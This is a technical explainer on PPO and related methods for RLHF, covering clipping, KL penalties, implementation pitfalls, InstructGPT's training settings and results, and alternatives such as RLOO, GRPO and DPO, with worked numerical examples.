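The simplest policy update multiplies each token's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability and takes one step in that direction. After that step the batch is out of date, because it was sampled from the policy before the update. Schulman and colleagues wanted to use each sample more than once because samples took a lot of computation to collect, but they noted in 2017 that repeating the simple update on the same batch often makes destructively large changes to the policy.

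Their method keeps track of how far each token's probability has moved since the policy wrote it:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, so $\rho_t$ is 1 for every token at the start of the updates. The log-ratio $\ell_t$ in the penalty instead compares the policy with the reference model. At generation, the policy already gave the example's first token 1.49 times the probability that the reference model did, but $\rho_t$ for that token still starts at 1.

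PPO then maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\Big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer of those two limits. With the usual $\epsilon=0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose the first token, which has an advantage of 0.85, reaches a ratio of 1.3 after two updates. The unclipped term is $1.3\times0.85=1.105$ and the clipped term is $1.2\times0.85=1.02$. The minimum is 1.02, which stays the same if the ratio changes a little, so the gradient for this token is zero and no longer pushes its probability up.

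Now suppose the advantage is −0.85 with the same ratio. The token has become more likely although it turned out worse than expected, perhaps because updates for other tokens raised it, since all tokens share the same weights. The unclipped term is now −1.105 and the clipped term −1.02. The minimum is −1.105, the gradient is still active, and it lowers the token's probability. A ratio of 0.7 gives the mirror image:

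| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +0.85 | 1.105 | 1.020 | 1.020 | None |
| 1.3 | −0.85 | −1.105 | −1.020 | −1.105 | Less likely |
| 0.7 | +0.85 | 0.595 | 0.680 | 0.595 | More likely |
| 0.7 | −0.85 | −0.595 | −0.680 | −0.680 | None |

Clipping stops an update only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction given by its advantage, so it never blocks an update that corrects a move in the wrong direction. It also doesn't strictly limit the ratio, because one large step can carry it from 1 to well past 1.2. Clipping then only removes the gradient that would push the ratio further.

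### Updating the value function

The value function trains on the same batch. Its target for each token is its old prediction plus the advantage, which gives 1.85, 1.90, 1.94 and 2.00 in the example. Its loss is the squared difference between its new prediction and that target. Its old prediction before the first token was 1.0, so the squared error there starts at 0.72.

Many implementations also clip this update. They compute the squared error twice, once with the new prediction and once with that prediction limited to within 0.2 of the old one, and use the larger error. If the prediction for the first token rises from 1.0 to 1.3, the clipped prediction is 1.2. That is further from the target of 1.85, so its error is used as the loss and the gradient is zero. Shen and colleagues describe this clipping as a stabilising detail that many implementations leave out.

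### How RLHF changed the original algorithm

RLHF uses the formulas of 2017 almost unchanged, but the setting is very different.

| | PPO in 2017 | PPO in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Simulated robots and 49 Atari games | Writing a response to a prompt |
| Starting policy | Random | A fine-tuned language model |
| Source of the reward | The simulator or game | A reward model fitted to human comparisons |
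| Timing of the reward | At many steps | One score at the end, plus a small KL term at each token |
| What follows an action | The simulator works out the next state | The software adds the token to the text |
| Passes over each batch | Several | Four for Ziegler and for Huang, one for Hu |
| KL penalty | Optional, between successive policies | Standard, from a fixed reference model |

The most important difference from training on Atari games is the source of the reward. A higher score in a game is a better result by definition, so an algorithm that raises the score faster is better. With a learned reward, faster optimisation also leads the policy sooner to outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The policy also starts as a language model that already writes well, so a bad update can do much more damage than it could to a random policy.

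#### Two different KL penalties

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues tested a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that wrote the current batch, so it returns to zero at the start of each new batch. They also tried adjusting its strength automatically, halving it if the policy moved less than two-thirds of a target distance and doubling it if the policy moved more than one and a half times that distance.

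RLHF's penalty measures the policy's distance from a reference model that stays fixed throughout the run. PPO's clipping limits only single updates, so it can't stop small changes from accumulating. If a token becomes 5% more likely with each batch, its probability ratio never comes near the clipping limit of 1.2, but after 50 batches the token is more than 11 times as likely as at the start. By then, the penalty on that token would have grown to about 0.12 points at $\beta=0.05$.

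Ziegler's team also adjusted their penalty automatically in some experiments, because runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds ended up at quite different distances from the reference model. Their rule changes $\beta$ by at most 2% at a time:

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\left(1+0.1\cdot\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}-\text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\right)$$

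With a target of 6 and a measured KL of 9, the relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. The blog post on Ziegler's code says this rule measures the distance from the previous policy, but the 2019 paper's formula uses the fixed original model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the KL penalty "the trust region of RLHF". In trust region policy optimization, PPO's more complicated predecessor, the trust region instead limits the size of each update.

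#### What the 2017 experiments found

Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting the update on seven simulated robotics tasks. They used three random seeds for each task and ran each for a million time steps. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, then averaged them over the 21 runs.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clipping at 0.1 | 0.76 |
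| Clipping at 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping at 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Best of three adaptive KL penalties | 0.74 |
| Best of four fixed KL penalties | 0.72 |
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |

The evidence for having some limit is strong, though the last figure exaggerates it. The average is negative only because of one task, in which a two-legged running robot ended up far worse than a random policy. There is weaker evidence that clipping is better than a KL penalty. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.08 higher than the best penalty setting, with three seeds per task, but clipping at 0.3 did worse than four of the seven penalty settings. The policies were also tiny by today's standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

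PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 of 49 Atari games, compared with 18 for ACER, a more complicated algorithm. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO therefore tended to learn faster but not to finish ahead, and the researchers presented simplicity as its main advantage over ACER.

#### Whether language models need clipping

Clipping can have an effect only if the policy is updated more than once on the same batch. With a single update per batch, every ratio is 1 when the gradient is computed, so the clipped and unclipped objectives are identical. Hu's team made one pass over each batch of 1,024, but split it into minibatches of 128, so the policy had already changed by the second of the eight updates.

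Clipping may not be enough to keep training stable over many passes per batch. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with between 1 and 16 passes per batch. They used GRPO, which has PPO's clipping but no value function, and set the KL penalty to zero. Training with clipping became unstable at around 8 passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations.

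They replaced clipping with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from 1:

$$\rho_tA_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t-1)^2$$

For a positive advantage, the new objective is highest at a ratio of $1+\epsilon$. In the example with a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of 0.85, clipping gives a slope of zero, while the new objective has a slope of −0.43, so the update moves the ratio back towards 1.2. Training stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy, though the reward rose more slowly at first.

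Çağatan and colleagues also tried the penalty in RLHF with an 8-billion-parameter model and another method without a value function. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, the score corrected for answer length was 11.3 with the penalty and 7.3 with clipping. The penalty scored slightly lower than clipping without the correction (17.1 compared with 18.2) and on Arena-Hard, another test of chat responses. The corrected result suggests that the policy trained with the penalty relied less on writing longer answers. Çağatan and colleagues were testing their own method, and their results don't show that clipping causes trouble at the one to four passes usual in RLHF.

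### Details that can spoil a run

The formulas leave out several choices that affect whether training works. Huang and colleagues documented many of them in their 2024 reproduction. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy, trained with these settings, to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Longer summaries won more often, which inflates this figure, but the PPO policies beat the supervised ones at every length.

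#### Probabilities that match

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be disabled. Otherwise, computing the same token's probability twice gives different results. The ratios would then differ from 1 before the policy had changed, and the KL penalty would contain noise unrelated to drift.

A sampling temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and the 2024 reproduction sampled at 0.7. The software must also apply the same temperature when it computes log-probabilities for the ratio and the penalty. In the earlier work on Ziegler's code, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse in an informal test without this adjustment.

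#### Starting the value function from the reward model

Huang's team initialised the value function with the reward model's weights, as OpenAI had done for summarisation, because random weights would give meaningless advantages at first. They cite earlier research in which this initialisation improved the first updates and reduced drift.

The copy is a useful but inaccurate start, because the reward model was trained only on its output at the end marker. In the summary with a final score of 0.65 described earlier, the reward model's output at the first token was −4.87. A value function copied from it would predict a terrible result for an acceptable response, making the tokens look much better than they are. Hu's team dealt with this by freezing the policy at first while the value function learned. They also gave the value function a learning rate 18 times as high as the policy's.

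#### Responses that never end

If a response reaches the maximum length without an end marker, there is no valid place to read the reward model's score. Huang's team sampled exactly 53 tokens from the policy, cut the text at the first end marker, and scored the response −1 if there was none. They suspect that Stiennon's team did the same, because the original summaries always ended properly. The practice goes back to Ziegler's style tasks, where any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 received −1.

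The fixed score works only if it is lower than what the policy would get by finishing. A score of −1 is not always low enough, because the zero point varies between reward models. In two examples from the 2024 reproduction, summaries from the 1-billion-parameter supervised model scored −3.4 and −4.0 with the largest reward model. A policy that began by writing such summaries would score higher by continuing until it reached the length limit. Developers can avoid this by scoring a few hundred responses from the starting policy and setting the fixed score below nearly all of their scores.

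#### Whitening the advantages and the rewards

*Whitening* a set of numbers means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Whitening the advantages in a batch evens out the size of the updates, much as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. Subtracting the mean can also change an advantage's sign. If the average advantage in the batch is 0.6, the last token of the example, at 0.50, ends up below zero, and training makes it less likely even though it did better than predicted. This correction helps when the value function's predictions are all too low, as they can be at the start.

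OpenAI's code also whitens the per-token rewards before computing advantages, but then adds the original mean back. Huang's team treated this step as optional and found that policies trained with it wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, although there was little difference at equal lengths.

A possible explanation is that whitening gives a nonzero reward to tokens that originally had none. Suppose every response in a batch has 30 tokens and scores 3, ignoring the KL terms. The per-token rewards for each response are 29 zeros and a 3, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Whitening and adding back the mean turns the 3 into about 5.5 and each zero into about −0.09. Each extra token then lowers the total reward, which creates an incentive for shorter responses that comes from neither the reward model nor the KL penalty. If the average score were −3, each zero would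 become about +0.09, creating an incentive for longer responses. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean avoids both effects.

#### The optimiser

The Adam optimiser can behave differently in two software libraries. OpenAI wrote its 2019 code in TensorFlow, and when Huang and colleagues rewrote it in PyTorch, the early updates were much more aggressive. Adam divides each step by a running measure of gradient size plus a small constant, and PyTorch's version makes that constant effectively much smaller at the start of training.

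They compared the two versions of Adam on the same recorded data after two passes. With PyTorch's version, the largest probability ratio was 1.81, against 1.23 with the original, and clipping affected 2.0% of tokens, against 0.5%. The approximate KL divergence from the old policy was six times as large. Rewriting Adam in the TensorFlow style brought all of these figures close to the original ones. The difference hardly affected the smallest GPT-2 model, but with the largest one the KL divergence from the reference model rose to 17.5 in one run. A sudden rise in the share of clipped tokens during the first few batches is therefore an easy way to detect that the updates are too large, long before anyone has read the policy's responses.

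## A complete run with its settings: InstructGPT

Although later models overtook InstructGPT (2022) long ago, it is still a useful example of the whole pipeline because Ouyang and colleagues published the size of each dataset, most of the training settings, and several experiments in which they changed one setting at a time.

### Three sets of prompts

| Stage | Labellers' prompts | Customers' prompts | Total | What people supplied |
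|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of several responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning. These prompts were less varied than their number suggests, because the team built several training examples from a single instruction by attaching different worked examples to it. The PPO prompts all came from customers, so PPO was the first stage in which the policy trained mainly on real requests.

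The team trained one supervised model for the published comparisons and another as the starting policy for PPO. For the comparison model, they trained on the example answers for 16 epochs and chose the final version by its reward-model score. For the starting policy, they trained for 2 epochs and mixed in 10% pretraining data.

### The PPO settings and what they imply

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
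| Episodes | 256,000 |
| Batch | 512 responses, split at random into 8 minibatches of 64 |
| Passes over each batch | 1 |
| Clipping range $\epsilon$ | 0.2 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.02 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 |
| Discount | None |
| Longest response | About 1,000 tokens |

A few divisions show the shape of the run:

$$\frac{256{,}000}{512}=500\ \text{sampling rounds},\qquad 500\times 8=4{,}000\ \text{updates},\qquad \frac{256{,}000}{31{,}144}\approx 8.2\ \text{rollouts per prompt}$$

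Each prompt received about eight responses, spread over the run. One pass through the prompts took about 61 batches, so the responses to a given prompt came from different versions of the policy. A batch usually contained no second response to the same prompt for comparison, so the algorithm used the value function to determine whether a score was good for that prompt.

Clipping had little effect. It can't change the gradient at the first minibatch of each round, because the policy is still the one that generated the responses. These first minibatches account for 500 of the 4,000 updates. By the eighth minibatch, the policy has taken seven steps, all on other responses, because the team used each response only once. A token's ratio can therefore leave the range from 0.8 to 1.2 only as a side effect of those steps.

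The team chose several of these values by experiment on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Among batch sizes from 64 to 1,024, people rated the results of 512 highest. Minibatches of 32 did slightly better than 64, but 64 made better use of the hardware. Training for more than 256,000 episodes did not help. The learning rate mattered more. Without the pretraining data described below, every run of the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models with a rate above $8.05\times10^{-6}$ diverged.

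#### The KL coefficient

Ouyang and colleagues also varied $\beta$ and had people rate the resulting policies. Values around 0.01 to 0.02 gave the best results, while 0 and 2 gave poor ones.

The formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty helps explain the failure at $\beta=2$. Ignoring the pretraining term, if one response scores 1 point higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=2$ this factor is only 1.65, so the policy can hardly move towards better responses. At 0.02 it is $e^{50}$, or more than $10^{21}$. A run of 4,000 small updates is unlikely to produce a change nearly that large, so the length of the run, as well as the penalty, probably limited the policy. The value 0.02 is only a starting point for a reward model with a different scale of scores.

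### PPO-ptx: mixing in pretraining data

In the first PPO runs, the policy got worse at several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. The researchers called this an "alignment tax". Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining text to the PPO objective:

$$\max_\theta\ J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

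Here $J_{\text{PPO}}$ is the average KL-penalised reward that PPO maximises, with the supervised model as the reference. In the new term, $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and $\gamma=27.8$ is the weight. This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the discount factor with the same symbol. The two parts are on different scales, so a weight of 27.8 does not mean that pretraining text counted 28 times as much as the reward. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

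For each minibatch, the software computes the PPO gradient and then the pretraining gradient, multiplies the pretraining gradient by 27.8, and adds the two before updating the weights. The team used eight pretraining examples per episode, about 2 million in all, which doubled the training time. With four per episode, the model's predictions of pretraining text often got worse during the run. With 32, people seemed to rate the policy somewhat higher in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long.

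The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with worked examples in the prompt | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English, with worked examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
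| HellaSwag, with worked examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, with worked examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without worked examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

PPO-ptx recovered most of what PPO lost on the first four rows. It barely helped on DROP without worked examples, because PPO was not the main cause of that loss. The supervised model had already dropped far below GPT-3 before PPO training began.

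Strengthening the KL penalty instead of adding pretraining data did not fully restore the reading scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. The team tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, measuring the penalty from the original GPT-3 and raising $\beta$ as far as 2, a hundred times the usual value. It probably failed because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve behaviour on a translation exercise. With pretraining data, any weight of 20 or more restored the same model's reading scores. Higher weights lowered the reward, though people's ratings hardly changed.

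### What people preferred

In the main test, labellers compared responses to prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. When GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, which gives worked examples of following instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT in 71 ± 4%. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

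GPT-3 might have done better with more careful prompting, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good few-shot prompt, and the team kept the one whose responses got the highest reward-model scores. The test prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

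On closed-domain tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These rates combine results from the three model sizes because such prompts were fairly rare.

Measured bias hardly changed. One test, Winogender, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a mechanic who had completed a repair. It measures how evenly a model divides its probability between the two, with an even split scoring 1. GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When the prompt asked for respectful and unbiased text, GPT-3 scored 0.796 and InstructGPT 0.696. The test counts any strong preference as bias, including one against the stereotype, and the researchers found no clear pattern in InstructGPT's preferences. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3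 when the prompt asked for respect, but no less without that request.

### How much PPO added to supervised fine-tuning

Labellers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, then the supervised model, then the PPO models. They preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter supervised model 73.4 ± 2% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula can be used to split the total gain between supervised training and the later stages. A win rate of 85% over GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 1.73 points, and 73.4% over the supervised model to 1.01. That would leave the supervised model 0.72 points ahead of GPT-3, a win rate of about 67%. By this estimate, the later stages produced almost 60% of the improvement. The split is only approximate, because the same calculation puts GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt slightly ahead of the supervised model, contrary to the labellers' ranking.

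The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of PPO. The later stages used rankings for 33,000 more prompts, and the supervised baseline had a different training schedule from the model that PPO started from. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, the team would have needed to compare it with another way of training on the same rankings.

The team also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both models did worse than the supervised baseline despite training on more data, winning 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with it. Public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification, while about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

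The two stages also affected truthfulness differently. Truthfulness was measured with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and trained models graded the answers. The table gives percentages for the 175-billion-parameter models with the standard prompt.

| Answers that were | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
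| True and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the share of true answers, but most of the additional true answers were uninformative. PPO produced answers that were both true and informative. Adding pretraining data reduced this gain somewhat, and far more in the smallest model, where the share of true and informative answers was 52.4% with plain PPO and 28.5% with PPO-ptx. When the team added an instruction to decline to answer unless completely certain, the share for the largest InstructGPT fell to 31.5%, not far above GPT-3's 24.2%.

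The PPO stage used more computation than any other stage after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 12 times as much, but less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Whose preferences, and whose text

The 85% figure measures how well InstructGPT pleased its small team of labellers on requests that OpenAI's customers sent. Ouyang and colleagues point out that customers' interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its site as long as possible. Labellers from outside the training group were hired through the same suppliers, so their agreement with that group is weak evidence about anyone else's preferences.

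Most of the comparisons used text from supervised models, so the reward model also risked being less accurate on text from an unfamiliar policy, an effect that Razin and colleagues later measured. The team could have reduced this problem by repeating the labelling and training more often, and they describe the method as repeatable.

InstructGPT could also accept a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that few training prompts contained false premises, so the policy had little chance to learn to reject them.

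### How newer open recipes differ

Researchers still use PPO with similar settings. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) includes a run with InstructGPT's clipping range of 0.2, but with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model. The run's KL coefficient was 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's.

Two NVIDIA recipes depart further from InstructGPT but keep a reward model trained on preferences. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is its successor. Both use RLHF as one of several reinforcement learning stages and replace PPO with GRPO.

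| Setting | InstructGPT | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, parameters | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | 8 and 14 billion | 30 billion, 3 billion active at a time |
| Reward model | 6 billion, scalar | 72 billion, scalar | 235 billion, generative |
| Prompts per batch | 512 | 128 | 128 |
| Responses per prompt in a batch | Usually 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Updates per batch | 8 | 1 | 1 |
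| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Longest response, tokens | About 1,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| Batches | 500 | About 800 | About 30 |
| Responses in total | 256,000 | About 820,000 | About 61,000 |
| Pretraining text mixed in | Yes | No | No |

With one update per batch, clipping never acts, and with GRPO there is no value function to train.

The relative sizes of the reward model and policy have also reversed. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a policy nearly 30 times as large, while the 2025 recipe uses a 72-billion-parameter reward model that is five to nine times as large as its policies. Wang and colleagues trained this reward model on 82,000 preference pairs and found that smaller ones gave more weight to style than to overall quality. Larger reward models were also more reliable on unfamiliar responses from the policy. The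 team took the prompts for training the policy from the reward model's training data, because other prompts often made training unstable.

This recipe uses neither a KL penalty nor pretraining data, both of which kept InstructGPT near its starting point, yet most benchmark scores still rose. For the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a chain of thought, RLHF raised the score on ArenaHard, a test of chat responses, from 70.0 to 90.1, and the score on a set of programming problems from 56.7 to 67.2, although the RLHF prompts contained no programming. The team attributes this to RLHF making the model less repetitive and wordy, so that it reasoned better within its length limit. The exception was IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys exact instructions such as a word limit. The score there fell from 70.8 to 50.1, partly because the reward model gave higher scores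 to qualities that conflict with such limits.

The 2026 recipe brings back a KL term to protect the model's other abilities. Its coefficient of 0.03 is not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 0.02, because the term is in the loss rather than the reward. The generative reward model compares every pair of responses to a prompt, for a total of 120 pairs per prompt and 15,360 per batch. Yang and colleagues also reward shorter responses, following *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA recipe in which responses quickly grew longer during RLHF. Most of that growth was in the chain of thought, which the reward model did not evaluate.

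## Choosing another update rule, or training on the comparisons directly

The two NVIDIA recipes kept the reward model and the fresh samples but replaced PPO, mainly because its value function takes up as much memory as the policy. Developers can also drop both the reward model and the sampling, and train the policy directly on the human comparisons.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, treats the whole response as one action. Its update follows the direction

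$$\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty and $b$ is a baseline, which does the job of the value function's prediction. As in PPO, subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the response $y$. Shen and colleagues give the proof:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

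The cheapest baseline is a running average of past rewards. It ignores the prompt, though, and a reward model's scores can have a different offset for every prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) solves this by sampling $k$ responses to each prompt and comparing each one with the average of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

The offset cancels, and because the baseline leaves out the response's own reward, the estimate stays unbiased.

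GRPO instead subtracts the whole group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipping and usually puts the KL term in the loss. The table shows what four methods do with a group of four responses, ignoring the KL penalty. The responses' scores have an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.61.

| Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage | Best-of-n training | Online DPO |
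|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.63 | Trains on it | Preferred response |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Discards it | Leaves it out |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 | Discards it | Rejected response |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 | Discards it | Leaves it out |

RLOO's advantages are the distances from the group average multiplied by $k/(k-1)$, which is 4/3 here and doesn't vary between prompts. GRPO's divisor does vary, so only GRPO amplifies noise when the scores are close together, as in the earlier narrow reward model example. If all four scores were equal, the model would learn nothing from the prompt under either method.

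GRPO's original objective also averages the loss over the tokens of each response. An advantage of −0.82 therefore penalizes each token of a 400-token response a quarter as much as each token of a 100-token response. This weaker per-token penalty on long bad responses can encourage length even if the reward model does not.

Removing the value function reduces the four 7-billion-parameter networks described earlier to three and cuts their memory from 252 to 140 gigabytes. But every token in a response then gets the same advantage, so a bad ending also lowers the advantage of a good opening. RLOO and GRPO also need several responses per prompt, so a batch of the same size contains fewer prompts.

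### Whether PPO's extra machinery helps

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that RLHF has little need for PPO's value function, which is there to make updates less noisy. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens, so noisy updates do less damage than they would to a randomly initialized policy. When they varied PPO's $\lambda$, the reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, where the value function serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and training went slightly better without it.

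They then compared several methods on the Reddit summaries and on HH-RLHF, using Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 7B. GPT-4 judged the outputs against the reference summaries for Reddit and against the responses people had preferred for HH-RLHF. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Pythia | HH-RLHF, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
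| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Best-of-4 training | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| Best-of-2 training | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The results show that RLOO works well without a value function, but they are much weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned PPO. The PPO policy based on LLaMA wrote responses averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, which suggests that something went wrong in that PPO run. Huang's team got a win rate of nearly 80% from PPO with a Pythia model of the same size on the same summarisation data, although they used GPT-3.5 as the judge, so their win rate is not directly comparable with the one in the RLOO results.

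RLOO is still exposed to the reward model's faults. Çağatan and colleagues used it in their RLHF experiment, and training with ordinary clipping lowered the policy's score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 59.6 to 47.0. Without a KL penalty, the score fell to 44.1. When they replaced clipping with their quadratic penalty, it fell only to 55.6, so the update rule made a difference even with advantages computed the same way.

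### Training on the best sample, or on the best and worst

In best-of-n training, developers sample several responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest reward model score, and train the policy on it with supervised fine-tuning. They then repeat the process with the new policy. The method needs no reinforcement learning software. Because generating, scoring and training are separate stages, the policy and the reward model don't have to be in memory at the same time.

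With best-of-n training, the policy never learns what to avoid, and it trains on the best of four responses even when all four are bad. In the results above, RLOO with two responses beat best-of-4 training in two of the three settings while generating half as many responses. Best-of-n training is also more sensitive to errors in the scores. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 to the scores, the reward from best-of-n training dropped far more than RLOO's, since one overrated response becomes the only training example for that prompt.

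Online DPO also uses the worst response. The reward model ranks fresh responses, and the policy trains on the best and worst with the DPO loss, which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Online DPO needs the same three networks as RLOO. The loss depends only on which response scored higher, so a pair scoring 2.0 and 0.5 counts the same as one scoring 2.0 and 1.9. *OPTune* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recovers some of the information about the size of the gap by giving more weight to pairs with a larger one.

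### From the KL-penalised objective to the DPO loss

DPO can do without a reward model because of the formula given earlier for the best possible policy under a KL penalty. The derivation starts from PPO's objective, written here for one prompt:

$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Call the policy from the earlier formula $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

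Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

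Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a comparison:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

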